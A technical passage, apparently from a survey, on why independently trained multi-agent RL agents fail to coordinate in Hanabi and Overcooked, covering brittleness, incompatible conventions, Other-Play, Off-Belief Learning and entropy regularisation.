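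Memory of a previous partner can also mislead an agent that adapts to its partners. *CooT* (2025) tested such an agent in Coordination Ring by suddenly replacing a partner it had played with for several episodes. The agent needed 3.67 episodes on average, and up to six, to reach the return it would have earned without a switch. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) replaced the partner's policy halfway through an episode. Both experiments measure how well an agent adjusts to another new partner, whereas the restart test pairs the agent with its training partner again.

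Keeping or clearing an agent's memory can even change the test result when the agent deliberately sabotages outsiders. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* describes how agents can learn a "handshake" when their training rewards them for doing badly with agents from other runs. One cook puts a plate in a strange place and sabotages the game if its partner doesn't pick the plate up. After a restart, the cook might continue the sabotage if it keeps its memory but might cooperate if its memory is cleared.

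Mixed-play, the remedy in that paper, is a training method that resembles the restart test. Each episode starts with a random mixture of self-play and cross-play moves, then switches without warning to self-play, where the agents receive the normal reward. The agents can no longer infer from a failed handshake that sabotage will be rewarded, so they learn to cooperate from states that mixed teams create. Agents trained this way should do well on a restart test, so their recovery would be weak evidence of how ordinary self-play agents behave.

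### Measuring how alike two partners are

Researchers can also compare policies without restarting any games. Yu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity*, measured how closely a new partner resembles the one an agent trained with. The agent plays with the new partner, and at each of that partner's decisions the researchers check what the old partner would have done with the same history. The score is the share of decisions on which the two agree:

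$$S_\pi(\pi_o, \pi_p) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim P(\pi, \pi_o)}\left[\mathbb{1}\{\pi_o(\tau) = \pi_p(\tau)\}\right].$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent's policy, $\pi_o$ the new partner's, $\pi_p$ the old partner's and $\tau$ a history from games between the agent and the new partner. The term in brackets is 1 when the old and new partners choose the same action and 0 otherwise.

Yu and colleagues trained ten Hanabi agents with each of three self-play algorithms and played 10,000 games with each of the 900 possible pairings. Scores rose almost linearly with the partners' similarity, with a correlation between 0.874 and 0.905 depending on the algorithm. The 900 pairings evidently include each agent with itself, where similarity is perfect and scores are usually high, so the correlation among pairings of different agents may be somewhat lower.

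The correlation cannot identify the cause of a gap, because brittleness and incompatible conventions would both produce the same correlation. A partner who acts like the old one keeps an agent in familiar states and also follows familiar conventions. In the idealised Button Game, if the new Alice presses the same button as the old one for a fraction $S$ of pets, Bob earns $10S$ on average. In the Cat-Dog game, $S$ is either 1 or 0, and Bob earns $20S - 10$. Bob's earnings rise linearly with $S$ in both games, although this is entirely due to brittleness in the Button Game and to conventions in the Cat-Dog game. Weak runs would also strengthen the correlation if they played unlike the others and scored badly with every partner.

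A low similarity score also doesn't mean that two policies are incompatible. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* shows two Overcooked teams that divide the work in the same way but walk different routes. Their members could swap partners without losing any reward, even though their actions would score as very different. Conversely, two policies can score as similar but be incompatible if one rare difference between them loses a lot of reward, as in the Brittle Bridge game.

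Pairings far from the line may therefore be more useful than the line. If two agents play very differently but score well together, they probably cope with each other's habits. If they agree on nearly every move but score badly, researchers can look for the few states where they choose differently and use those for a restart test.

Yu and colleagues also tried to reduce agents' dependence on similar partners by replacing a fifth of the partner's actions with random ones late in training. Mean cross-play scores rose with all three algorithms, and the largest increase was from 7.7 to 11.4. This experiment doesn't isolate a cause either, because random actions both take an agent to new states and make its partner's signals less reliable.

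### When returns hide a lack of cooperation

All of these tests rely on returns to some extent, but a team can earn a good return with little cooperation. In *Who is Helping Whom?*, Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2026) measured cooperation in Overcooked by counting constructive hand-overs. A hand-over occurs when one cook's action makes a later action by the other possible, for instance when one puts an onion on a counter and the other picks it up. It is constructive if the object ends up contributing to the team's goal rather than just going back and forth between the cooks.

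One study tested four types of agent designed for unfamiliar partners. Two of them, COLE and HSP, looked equally good by their returns in Counter Circuit, where either cook can make soup alone. Both earned 120 in self-play, but the COLE pair averaged 10.2 constructive hand-overs and the HSP pair only 1.8.

The pattern was similar when the agents played with people. The correlation between reward and constructive hand-overs was 0.81 in Forced Coordination but only 0.19 in Counter Circuit. The first figure is high partly because nobody can serve a soup in Forced Coordination without handing something over. The second is more informative, since it shows that reward is a poor guide to cooperation when cooperation is optional.

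High cross-play scores in Counter Circuit could therefore mean that agents have learned to work around each other rather than to cooperate in compatible ways. Working around a partner may be a good strategy, but it can fail when the partner expects help. Biswas and colleagues paired the agents with a cook scripted to pass onions across the counter. HSP agents, which had scored 120 with each other, scored 0 with this partner and ignored every onion it offered. COLE agents scored 36 and ignored 89% of the offers. When paired with people, the four types of agent left 70% to 98% of offers unused in Counter Circuit, compared with 37% to 41% in Forced Coordination.

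An agent that ignores an onion on a counter may never have learned to use onions it finds there, may expect its partner to carry them to the pot, or may have had a quicker option. One of Knott and colleagues' state tests covers almost the same situation. The agent needs an onion, one is lying on a counter, and the agent should pick it up. An agent that fails this test even with its own training partner is brittle. If an agent passes but still ignores onions that a new partner leaves on counters, its expectations about partners become a more likely explanation.

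## Testing for incompatible conventions

If both original teams recover from the states in which a mixed team failed, incompatible conventions become the likely explanation. But this argument works by elimination, so it is only as strong as the search for other causes. Direct evidence would identify a signal or habit that agents from two training runs use often but in conflicting ways, and that makes a team fail when one partner changes it.

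Cross-play scores can't provide that evidence. *ConventionPlay* (2026) describes a convention as a feature of two agents' joint behaviour, such as driving on the right, that is enough for them to coordinate once they know it. But it identifies conventions among trained agents from the cross-play matrix, counting policies as compatible if they earn a high return together. By that standard, even the brittle teams in the Button Game would count as following incompatible conventions.

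### Relabelling one partner

Symmetries allow a more direct test. Let $\phi$ be a relabelling of a game's states, actions and observations. It is a symmetry if the transitions, rewards and observations stay the same:

$$T(\phi(s')\mid\phi(s),\phi(a)) = T(s'\mid s,a), \quad R(\phi(s),\phi(a)) = R(s,a), \quad O(\phi(o)\mid\phi(s),\phi(a)) = O(o\mid s,a).$$

The Other-Play paper by Hu and colleagues gives the example of a robot in a room with its goal in the centre. Flipping the room left to right changes nothing if the robot's "left" and "right" actions are swapped too.

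A symmetry also turns one policy into another. If $\tau$ is what an agent has seen and done so far, the relabelled policy is

$$\phi(\pi)(\phi(a)\mid\phi(\tau)) = \pi(a\mid\tau).$$

Relabelling turns a policy that always swerves left into one that always swerves right. Relabelling both members of a team never changes its return, so a relabelled partner is as competent as the original. If relabelling only one member lowers the return, suboptimal training cannot be the reason.

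The Other-Play objective is the average return when one member of the team receives a random relabelling from the set of symmetries $\Phi$:

$$J_{\mathrm{OP}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\phi\sim\Phi}\left[J(\pi^1,\phi(\pi^2))\right].$$

Hu and colleagues train agents to maximise this quantity by giving each agent its own random relabelling in every training episode. Researchers can also calculate it for trained agents and compare it with their self-play return. *Expected Return Symmetries* (Muglich, Forkel and colleagues, 2025) defines a team as having broken a symmetry incompatibly if its self-play return $J(\pi)$ is greater than $J_{\mathrm{OP}}(\pi)$.

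In the Cat-Dog game, swapping cats and dogs is a symmetry. A team that turns the light on for cats scores 10 in self-play. If the labels are swapped for Alice only, she turns it on for dogs and the team scores −10, so the Other-Play value, which averages the two scores, is 0. The mean cross-play score is also 0 when the two conventions are equally common, but this test needs only one training run. A team that removes the wall scores the same under either labelling, so it passes the test.

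Agents trained on the Button Game fail the same test for a different reason. Swapping two buttons along with their bulbs is a symmetry of the game, and after this relabelling, Alice lights bulbs that her Bob has never seen. In the idealised version with ten buttons, the team's return falls from 10 to 1, as it does in cross-play. A drop under relabelling shows that an agent depends on an arbitrary choice by its partner, but it doesn't show whether more practice would remove that dependence. To find out, researchers should train the agents on more varied states before applying the test. The drop would then disappear in the Button Game but remain in the Cat-Dog game.

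Researchers can also apply one relabelling at a time to find which labels a convention depends on. If swapping red and blue for one player lowers a Hanabi team's score a lot, but swapping green and white lowers it only a little, the agents probably give red or blue hints a special meaning.

### How Hanabi agents respond to hints

Hu and colleagues also looked for conventions in what agents do. They recorded how often each Hanabi agent followed each of its partner's actions with each of its own, over 1,000 self-play games. In symbols, they estimated

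$$P(a_t^i\mid a_{t-1}^j),$$

where $a_{t-1}^j$ is the partner's last action and $a_t^i$ the agent's reply. Their plots show replies to each colour and number hint, with separate entries for playing or discarding each of the five cards in the hand. For each training method, they compared the agent that had the best cross-play score with its worst partner.

With SAD alone, the two agents replied very differently. One used a hint of the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", while the other took the same hint to mean "play your second card". This difference is much better evidence of incompatible conventions than a low score. Each reply comes from games with the agent's own partner, so lack of practice is unlikely to explain it.

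The plots are only a rough guide, as Hu and colleagues acknowledge. They average over whole games, but a hint may mean one thing early in a game and another near the end. Two agents with the same conventions could also appear to reply differently because they receive the same hint in different situations. A stricter comparison would give both agents the same game history and change only the final hint.

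Agents trained with Other-Play used colour hints in a way that was easier to understand, usually to tell a partner to keep a card or to prepare for a number hint about the same card. Hu and colleagues asked 20 members of a board-game club to play one game with such an agent and one with an earlier self-play agent. The players averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. When different people played the same deck with each agent, the Other-Play agent scored higher on 15 of the 20 decks and tied on two.

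The self-play agent had averaged 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their seed. Its score with people shows that compatibility between such similar runs can be a poor guide to performance with other partners. The two agents also came from different training set-ups, so Other-Play may not account for the entire difference.

### Conventions that survive relabelling

Colour relabelling cannot reveal every convention in Hanabi. Swapping the colours does not affect an agent that uses any colour hint to mean "play your fifth card", as Hu and colleagues' worst Other-Play partner did. Such an agent passes the test but still miscoordinates with a partner that interprets colour hints differently.

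Treutlein and colleagues proved that this problem can occur even when researchers know every symmetry and training works perfectly. In their two-stage lever game, two players each pull one of two levers in each of two rounds. They earn 1 each time they match and lose 1 each time they don't. Each player sees which lever the other pulled before the second round.

Without shared labels, the players can only guess in the first round, and they match half the time. If they match, they can then coordinate by both repeating their choice or both switching. These two policies score equally well under Other-Play, because neither depends on which lever is which. If the players don't match, both policies choose at random again.

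A team earns 0 on average in the first round and ½ in the second if both agents repeat or both switch. If one agent repeats and the other switches, they fail in the second round whenever they matched in the first, and their expected return is −½. Relabelling the levers cannot reveal this clash because each team does equally well with relabelled copies of itself.

Hu and colleagues argued that Other-Play was the best rule designers could agree on, but their proof wrongly assumed that Other-Play has only one best policy. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that the existence of several best policies, rather than poor optimisation, may explain the gap of more than 8 points that remained when Hu and colleagues added Other-Play to SAD. The "fifth card" convention is consistent with that explanation.

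Treutlein and colleagues proposed a tie-breaking rule as a remedy. Each designer trains several Other-Play policies, scores them with a randomly initialised neural network that all designers share, and keeps the highest-scoring one. When each designer had 32 policies to choose from, cross-play scores came close to the theoretical best in both test games. But Treutlein and colleagues point out that agreeing on an arbitrary scoring network is itself a convention. A preference for simple policies would be easier to justify, and it would favour repeating over switching.

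The tie disappears if there are three levers. After a match, "repeat" is the only option that needs no further agreement, because the other two levers look alike. After a mismatch, both players can choose the one lever that neither has pulled. So whether symmetries are enough depends on details of the game. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) raises a related problem. If several objects still look the same during an episode, removing arbitrary conventions doesn't determine which one agents should choose. Its method uses shared attention as an additional cue.

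### Learned symmetries are only approximate

Other-Play needs a list of symmetries, which can be hard to compile. Hanabi's 120 colour permutations are obvious, but the symmetries of a kitchen depend on its layout. Muglich and colleagues propose learning useful relabellings from experience instead.

One way to test for incompatible conventions is to look for expected return symmetries, which are relabellings that turn any optimal self-play policy into another optimal one. Such a relabelling may change the rules of the game. In one example, two players can coordinate on either of two actions for the same total reward, but one action pays immediately and the other a step later. Swapping the actions changes when the reward arrives, so it is not a true symmetry of the game. But it still turns one successful convention into the other, and agents that learned different conventions would fail to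 coordinate.

To learn these relabellings in Hanabi, each agent first trained six self-play policies. It then chose pairs of actions to swap, such as two hints, and trained a network to alter the observations so that the six policies still scored well after the swap. In effect it maximised

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi\sim\Pi'}\left[J(\phi_\theta(\pi))\right],$$

where $\Pi'$ is the set of trained policies and $\theta$ the network's weights. Extra terms encouraged relabellings that could be combined and reversed. The agent tried 64 swaps and kept the 11 relabellings that best preserved the score.

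| Hanabi training | Self-play | Mean cross-play | Median cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 24.04 | 4.02 | 0.12 |
| Other-Play with 120 colour symmetries | 23.81 | 8.61 | 8.14 |
| Other-Play with 11 learned relabellings | 23.74 | 21.64 | 22.03 |

The learned relabellings helped far more than the exact ones, which suggests that colour choices accounted for only a small part of these agents' incompatibility. However, partners with altered policies also create new situations, so some of the gain may come from better state coverage.

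The method depends heavily on the policies used to learn the relabellings, and it can only swap actions and observations one for one. It therefore fails in the two-stage game with two levers, just as ordinary Other-Play does. In a kitchen from OvercookedV2, it reduced the gap between self-play and cross-play scores to 12, from about 156 with self-play training, but mostly because the self-play score fell from 162 to 28. The cross-play score rose only from 6.7 to 15.8.

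### Ignoring what a partner's actions might mean

Off-Belief Learning is a different approach to conventions that does not need a list of symmetries. Suppose a Hanabi player learns from a hint that one of their cards is green. The player can be certain of the colour whatever the partner intended. If the team only gives colour hints about playable cards, the player can also infer that the card is safe to play, but that inference depends on a convention.

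In their Off-Belief Learning paper, Hu and colleagues remove the inference by training a policy $\pi_1$ on the assumption that a fixed policy $\pi_0$ produced all past actions, while $\pi_1$ will produce all future ones. For a player who has seen and done $\tau^i$, the value of the situation is

$$\sum_{h} \Pr(h\mid\tau^i,\pi_0)\; V_{\pi_1}(h).$$

The sum runs over every full history $h$ that fits what the player knows. Each history is weighted by its probability if everyone had followed $\pi_0$, and $V_{\pi_1}(h)$ is the expected future return if everyone now follows $\pi_1$. If $\pi_0$ acts at random, a green hint is equally likely whether or not the card is playable, so the player learns only the card's colour from it. The player still expects partners to act competently from now on, so giving useful hints is worthwhile.

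To score an action during training, the algorithm uses a belief model to draw another hand that fits what the player knows, then simulates the next moves from there instead of from the actual game. For a given $\pi_0$ and a fixed amount of randomness in the new policy, there is only one solution, so independent runs should agree. This guarantee requires players to move in turn. Designers can split simultaneous moves into an artificial order, but they would need to agree on the order because it may affect the policy.

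At level 1, $\pi_0$ acts at random. At each higher level, $\pi_0$ is the policy from the level below. Hu and colleagues tested four levels with three other agents: rank bot, one of the Other-Play runs; colour bot, a similar agent that earned extra reward for colour hints early in training; and clone bot, which imitates people.

| Hanabi agent | Self-play | Cross-play | With rank bot | With colour bot | With clone bot |
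|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 7.29 | 0.18 | 0.83 |
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 22.81 | 4.05 | 8.55 |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 10.83 | 13.21 | 13.56 |
| Level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 15.99 | 18.74 | 16.03 |
| Level 3 | 23.93 | 23.68 | 15.61 | 20.68 | 16.54 |
| Level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 14.46 | 21.78 | 16.76 |

Level 1 agents almost never had to guess what a hint implied. They knew both the colour and the number of more than 60% of the cards they played. They knew only the number of another 28%, but the ones Hu and colleagues inspected were safe to play whatever their colour.

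The level 1 score gives a rough idea of how much conventions are worth in Hanabi. SAD agents lose 21.45 points when they change partners. Grounded play could recover about 18.4 of them, and the other 3 would be lost for lack of conventions. That loss is probably an overestimate, since level 4 agents from different runs average 23.76. These agents use conventions, but conventions cause a gap only when they differ between runs, and each run derives them in the same way from the same random starting policy.

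Other-Play illustrates how cross-play can hide a difference in conventions. Agents from its separate training runs consistently learned to use number hints to tell a partner to play a card, so they averaged 21.77 with each other. They averaged 4.05 with colour bot, which used colour hints for the same purpose.

These results show what agents can achieve without arbitrary conventions, but they don't show why the original SAD agents fail with new partners. Off-Belief Learning also changes the histories that agents learn from. To find out whether trained agents rely on conventions, researchers need to examine their moves.

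### How much a successful play depends on conventions

Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, examined individual plays in Hanabi. Before each play, they calculated the exact probability that it would fail, using only the literal content of past hints and the cards in view. If players succeed more often than these probabilities predict, they probably know something that the hints didn't literally tell them. The convention gap is the difference:

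$$\Delta = \text{mean predicted failure rate} - \text{actual failure rate}.$$

For Off-Belief Learning, the gap between the literal failure probability and the actual failure rate rose from 1.6 percentage points at level 1 to 21.7 at level 5. Most of the increase came from the rule that a colour hint marks a card as playable. When level 5 agents played a card immediately after a colour hint about it, the literal failure probability averaged 41.1%, but only 0.8% of the plays failed.

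People who played on a website whose community teaches a set of conventions had a gap of 26.2 points. They also used a convention that the agents had not learned, in which a hint about one card means that the partner should play another. When people played a card that had received no hint immediately after a colour hint about a different card, the risk of failure based on literal information was 69.6%, but the actual failure rate was 5.7%. The measure therefore identifies an exact situation in which one of these people and a level 5 agent would be likely to misunderstand each other.

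Fukushima and Puphal tested how much agents relied on particular conventions by blocking the plays that used them. Blocking any common play can disrupt a team, so they compared the result with that of blocking equally frequent plays at random. Blocking the most important category at level 5 lowered the score by 0.39 points, while the random control lowered it by 0.27. The 0.12-point difference is too small to distinguish from zero.

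Agents often had another way to use the same information. When Fukushima and Puphal blocked immediate responses to colour hints, agents made many of the blocked plays a turn later, and the score fell from 24.10 to 22.07. Forbidding agents to play any card they knew only by its hinted colour lowered the score by 5.77 points. Blocking the top eight categories together lowered it by 1.84 points, more than twice the sum of the drops from blocking each one separately. Blocking one signal at a time can therefore make a convention look unimportant when agents have a substitute.

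A positive convention gap can arise without any agreement between partners, for example when one of them tends to hint at playable cards. Agents can also rely on conventions and still be compatible, as the high cross-play scores of the later Off-Belief Learning levels show. To test for incompatibility, researchers could calculate the gap separately for self-play and for mixed teams. If players make the same kinds of risky plays after the same hints, but these plays start to fail with new partners, agents from the two runs probably attach different meanings to the hints.

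### Looking for one policy that suits every partner

Another test leaves the partners as they are and asks whether a new agent could play well with all of them. Suppose that $m$ runs supply the partners $\pi_1^2,\ldots,\pi_m^2$. The best response to this group is

$$\pi_{\mathrm{BR}} = \arg\max_\pi \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}J(\pi,\pi_i^2).$$

If this policy earns about as much with each partner as the partner's original teammate does, the agents did not need to share a convention in advance. In the Button Game, a Bob who knows every bulb earns 10 with every Alice. In Cat-Dog, a Bob who is equally likely to meet an Alice with either signalling convention can do no better than bail out, which earns at most 1 instead of 10. The difference is how much he would gain from knowing his partner's convention.

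A good result is possible even if the partners' conventions are incompatible with each other. In the Narrow Tunnel game, an agent could wait to see whether its partner moves and then do the opposite. It would lose about a turn but play well with partners from both kinds of run, even though partners from different kinds get stuck when paired with each other.

*Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* introduced Fictitious Co-Play, which approximates this best response. The method trains a set of self-play agents and saves a frozen version of each at several stages of training. It then trains a new agent with partners chosen at random from these saved versions. The original experiments in Overcooked used 32 self-play agents with three versions of each: untrained, halfway to its final reward and fully trained.

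Including the early versions in training greatly improved performance. With new self-play partners, agents trained on all the versions averaged 11.2 deliveries an episode, compared with 6.9 for agents trained only on the final versions. With a model of human play, the averages were 10.6 and 4.7. Early versions have few sophisticated conventions, so they probably help by exposing agents to mistakes and unusual states. This fits the view that poor state coverage is a major problem in standard Overcooked. However, some of the test partners were also only partly trained, which gave an advantage to agents that had practised with such partners.

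A poor score is much harder to interpret than a good one, because the new agent may have had too little memory, too little training or too few partners, even if a policy that suits every partner exists. A useful control is to train a separate best response to each partner with the same network and training time. If these agents also do badly, the training is too weak to settle the question. If they do well but the shared agent fails with the same partners even after much longer training, incompatible conventions become a more convincing explanation. Tests with partners from new runs can then show whether the result applies beyond the training group.

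### Hidden recipes in OvercookedV2

Gessler and colleagues designed OvercookedV2 to make conventions matter. Its cooks see only two squares in each direction and start in random places. These changes alone would not require communication, so the game also picks one of two recipes and displays it where only one cook can see it. A correct dish earns 20 points and a wrong one loses 20. Without the penalty, a cook could ignore its partner and alternate between the two dishes.

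There are three kinds of kitchen, each with a simpler and a harder version:

- In Grounded Coordination, as in the Cat-Dog game, the informed cook can use a free private signal or pay to reveal the recipe, here by pressing a button.
- In Test-Time Protocol Formation, there is no such button, but the cooks learn whether each delivery was correct. They can use this feedback to work out what a new partner's signals mean.
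- In Demo Cook, the cooks have neither a button nor feedback. The informed cook can reveal the recipe by putting a suitable ingredient in the pot.

Gessler and colleagues compared ordinary self-play with state-augmented self-play, which starts training episodes from states that mixed teams reached. They also tested Other-Play, which swapped the two ingredients at random for each agent, and Fictitious Co-Play with eight self-play agents and three versions of each. The entries below are average self-play and cross-play scores for ten runs.

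| Kitchen | Ordinary self-play | State-augmented | Other-Play | Fictitious Co-Play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded Coordination Simple | 154, −55 | 156, −17 | 122, 4 | 64, 46 |
| Grounded Coordination Ring | 164, −12 | 165, −16 | 121, −9 | 86, 6 |
| Test-Time Simple | 145, −81 | 161, −55 | 121, −3 | 35, 6 |
| Test-Time Wide | 194, −30 | 137, −12 | 175, −11 | 95, 23 |
| Demo Cook Simple | 172, 36 | 170, 112 | 149, 47 | 22, 1 |
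| Demo Cook Wide | about 180, 40 | 192, 60 | 162, 62 | 45, 13 |

A team that delivers nothing scores 0, so the negative scores show that stalling is not the whole problem. Cooks may be misreading each other, but a cook that always made the same dish would also lose points whenever the recipe called for the other. Recordings are better evidence of misreading. Gessler and colleagues saw self-play agents use an ingredient on the middle counter as a signal, and saw mixed teams either stall or keep delivering the wrong dish.

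Researchers could confirm such a convention by swapping the ingredient on the counter for the other one during a self-play game, without changing the recipe. If the partner then cooks the other dish, the ingredient is acting as a signal. If the same ingredient leads to different dishes in two training runs, the runs have incompatible conventions. This would be direct evidence, because both partners respond confidently to a familiar object.

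Other-Play raised average cross-play scores in all six kitchens, but in the first four they were only between −11 and 4, roughly what a team could get by guessing. The agents still scored above 120 in self-play, so they were communicating with their own partners. Treutlein and colleagues' lever game suggests one possible reason. An informed cook could put out the ingredient that the recipe needs, or always put out the other one. Both rules still work when the ingredients swap names, so Other-Play doesn't favor either, but agents that follow different rules will misunderstand each other. The comparison with self-play is imperfect because the Other-Play agents trained for 50 million steps instead of 30 million and with twice the entropy coefficient.

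Fictitious Co-Play had the best cross-play scores in the first four kitchens and the worst in the two Demo Cook kitchens. The gaps between its self-play and cross-play scores were small partly because its self-play scores were also low. In Demo Cook Simple, for instance, its agents averaged only 22 in self-play and 1 in cross-play. Gessler and colleagues suggest that playing with a copy of itself may be unfamiliar to an agent that trained only with frozen self-play agents, and that eight of these may be too few. Because the agents trained only with self-play partners, answering the best-response question would require pairing them with such partners, including new ones, instead of with other Fictitious Co-Play agents.

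The effects of state augmentation varied widely between kitchens. In Grounded Coordination Ring, cross-play went from −12 to −16 while self-play stayed high, as expected if the runs used incompatible signals. In Demo Cook Simple, cross-play rose from 36 to 112 with almost no change in self-play, so brittleness seems to have caused much of the loss there, even though the recipe was hidden. An ingredient in the pot is a fairly natural clue to the recipe, and agents may have needed practice in more situations before they could use it. Mixed teams still scored 58 points less than original teams, which could reflect incompatible conventions, remaining brittleness or both.

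The contrast between these kitchens is less certain than it appears from the averages. Counting each run only once gives a standard error of roughly 43 for the 76-point rise in Demo Cook Simple and 44 for the 4-point fall in Grounded Coordination Ring. The true errors are probably smaller, but there could still be a moderate benefit in the second kitchen. Hidden recipes also make it easier for the shared buffer of starting states to give every run the same convention, for instance if most saved states with an onion on the counter also have an onion recipe.

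## Dividing the gap when one change affects several causes

State augmentation and Other-Play each target one cause of the gap. Many other methods affect several causes at once, so they can raise cross-play scores without showing why the original agents failed. Entropy regularisation is the clearest example, even though researchers change only one number to use it.

### Why high entropy makes separate runs agree

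Entropy measures how random a choice is. For an agent that has seen and done $\tau$, it is

$$\mathrm{Ent}(\pi(\cdot\mid\tau)) = -\sum_a \pi(a\mid\tau)\log\pi(a\mid\tau).$$

A policy's entropy is zero if the agent always takes the same action and highest if all actions are equally likely. Entropy regularisation adds a bonus for entropy during training, multiplied by a coefficient $\alpha$. Researchers usually keep $\alpha$ small, so that agents explore a little and then settle on a policy.

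Forkel and colleagues studied much larger coefficients and proved that every Dec-POMDP has a finite threshold for $\alpha$ above which training ends at the same policy wherever it starts. This policy treats two options alike if a symmetry of the game swaps them. Exchanging players between runs above the threshold does not change the return, so the gap is zero.

The proof begins with the case where the bonus completely outweighs the reward. Training then has a single resting point, where every agent acts uniformly at random. As the coefficient falls, this point moves gradually and for a while remains the only one. Relabelling a resting point with a symmetry gives another resting point or the same one, so if there is only one, relabelling must leave it unchanged.

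At a resting point, the agents' choices satisfy

$$\pi(a\mid\tau) \propto \exp\!\left(\frac{Q(a\mid\tau)}{\alpha}\right),$$

where $Q(a\mid\tau)$ is the expected return after action $a$ if everyone keeps to the current policies. A larger $\alpha$ brings the probabilities closer together.

In the three-action game, matching on either of the first two actions earns 2, and the third action safely earns 1. At $\alpha = 1.2$, the formula gives these actions probabilities of 28%, 28% and 44%, and a team averages 0.69. The formula also puts the threshold at about 1.1. In Forkel and colleagues' experiments, it was between 1.0 and 1.2.

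Agents this random play badly, so Forkel and colleagues add a greedy step after training, in which each agent always takes its most likely action. In the example, both players then choose the third action and earn 1 with any partner. This often works because, under the formula, the most likely action also has the highest expected return, even if only by a small margin. But that expected return assumes a partner who still acts randomly, so the greedy choice can be poor when the best action depends on whether the partner does.

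The theorem covers an idealised form of training, in which agents store separate probabilities for every possible history and follow the exact gradient in infinitely small steps. An earlier version of the paper extended the guarantee to ordinary steps with noisy gradient estimates. Forkel and colleagues later found a mistake in that part of the proof and withdrew it, though they still believe the claim. Neither version covers neural networks, so the prediction has to be tested experimentally in larger games.

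The theorem also depends on the form of the bonus. PPO rewards randomness only in the current choice. Some other algorithms also reward agents for reaching situations where they can act randomly later, and the theorem fails for those. Forkel and colleagues give a version of the three-action game in which a successful match leads to an extra round with ten meaningless choices. In this game, a larger bonus for future randomness makes matching more attractive, which strengthens the arbitrary convention.

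### High entropy in Hanabi, Overcooked and Yokai

In Hanabi, Forkel and colleagues compared PPO agents trained with a coefficient of 0.01 to agents trained with 0.05, or 0.08 in five-player games. All scores below were measured after the greedy step.

| Players | Low entropy: self-play, cross-play | High entropy: self-play, cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.51, 15.45 | 24.48, 24.45 |
| 3 | 24.76, 3.57 | 24.48, 24.28 |
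| 4 | 24.59, 0.31 | 24.34, 24.10 |
| 5 | 24.09, 0.32 | 23.32, 21.27 |

With two players, the cross-play score rose by 9 points while the self-play score fell by 0.03. The high-entropy agents also beat the best earlier result, 24.30, which came from a much more specialised method.

The size of the improvement is less certain than the final score. Each two-player average comes from four runs, and the paper's appendix reports four more low-entropy runs, apparently with the same settings, that averaged 22.78 in cross-play. The high-entropy result was much more stable, at 24.48 in the appendix, so high entropy would have added only 1.7 points in this comparison.

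In Overcooked, Forkel and colleagues raised the entropy coefficient to 0.50, while the earlier studies they knew of had used at most 0.1. Cross-play after the greedy step sometimes kept improving up to 0.50. Self-play sometimes improved too, which suggests that the low-entropy agents in those cases had been suboptimal even with their own partners.

In Yokai, the gap closed only when the entropy coefficient was so high that the agents could no longer learn the game. But a smaller increase helped when Wolski and colleagues trained Other-Play agents with three types of neural network. All three did better with a coefficient of 0.05 than with 0.01. Entropy can therefore reduce suboptimality at one setting and cause it at another.

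*Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* found similar variation in two other games. In a foraging game where two agents must collect each apple together, higher entropy raised both self-play and cross-play scores. In OvercookedV2's Demo Cook Simple kitchen, the best entropy coefficient raised the cross-play score from 104 to 125. Cross-play matched self-play only at higher coefficients, where self-play scores had dropped substantially.

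### When agents are too random to cooperate

The resting-point formula explains why Forkel and colleagues' high-entropy agents bailed out of the Cat-Dog game when removing the wall carried a penalty of 8. The calculation below is not in their paper.

At $\alpha = 8$, when Bob can see the pet, he names it correctly 71% of the time, bails out 23% of the time and otherwise guesses wrong. He earns 6.8 on average. If the penalty for removing the wall is 3, Alice expects 3.8 from removing it, which beats the 1 she gets by bailing out. If the penalty is 8, she expects −1.2, so she bails out. The greedy step comes too late to help, because it preserves her preference for bailing out.

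A lower coefficient would make Bob more reliable, but it would also let arbitrary conventions return. By the same formula, the light stops carrying a meaning only when $\alpha$ is above about 8, however many points Alice loses by removing the wall. She prefers removing an 8-point wall to bailing out only when $\alpha$ is below about 4, so no single coefficient satisfies both conditions. The calculated threshold of about 8 agrees with the experiments on the 3-point wall, where Bob still read a meaning into the light at $\alpha = 7.9$ but not at $\alpha = 8.1$.

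High entropy can also make agents overlook the one option that stands out. In another of Forkel and colleagues' games, two players earn 3 for matching on either of two actions, 2 for matching on a third, and nothing otherwise. With a random partner, the 3-point actions look better, so both players favour them equally. If they pick between the two at random, they average 1.5, but they would earn 2 every time if both chose the third action.

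In the Card Alignment Game from *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play*, two agents point at cards for seven steps and then privately choose one of five, earning 1 if they choose the same card. Ordinary self-play agents succeed with their own partners but score at chance with new ones. No entropy coefficient raised cross-play above chance, even at 100,000. The original agents failed because their conventions were incompatible, but removing those conventions left them with no way to agree on a card. So a change that fails to improve cross-play doesn't rule out the cause it was meant to address.

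### Why a smaller gap does not identify the cause

High entropy can close the gap in both of the small guessing games, but for different reasons. In the Button Game, it makes Alice press every button during training, so Bob's policy is no longer brittle. In the Cat-Dog game with a 3-point wall, it stops Alice from using the light consistently, which removes the convention.

Self-play scores help tell the causes apart in these games, because they fall only in Cat-Dog. They help less in Hanabi, where they hardly changed. That could happen if the change had fixed brittleness, but the runs may also have settled on the same useful conventions without lowering their scores. Forkel and colleagues' theorem makes the second explanation a natural one, because it predicts that separate runs will end up alike.

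Results from Overcooked give this explanation some support. In *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025) trained five self-play runs with an entropy coefficient of 0.01 and five with 0.05. In the Forced Coordination layout, runs with the same coefficient tended to play well together, but the two groups were completely incompatible with each other. High entropy seems to have given agents similar habits rather than mainly teaching them to handle more states, which should have helped them cope with the other group. However, the low-entropy partners may have been brittle, and that alone could make the mixed teams fail.

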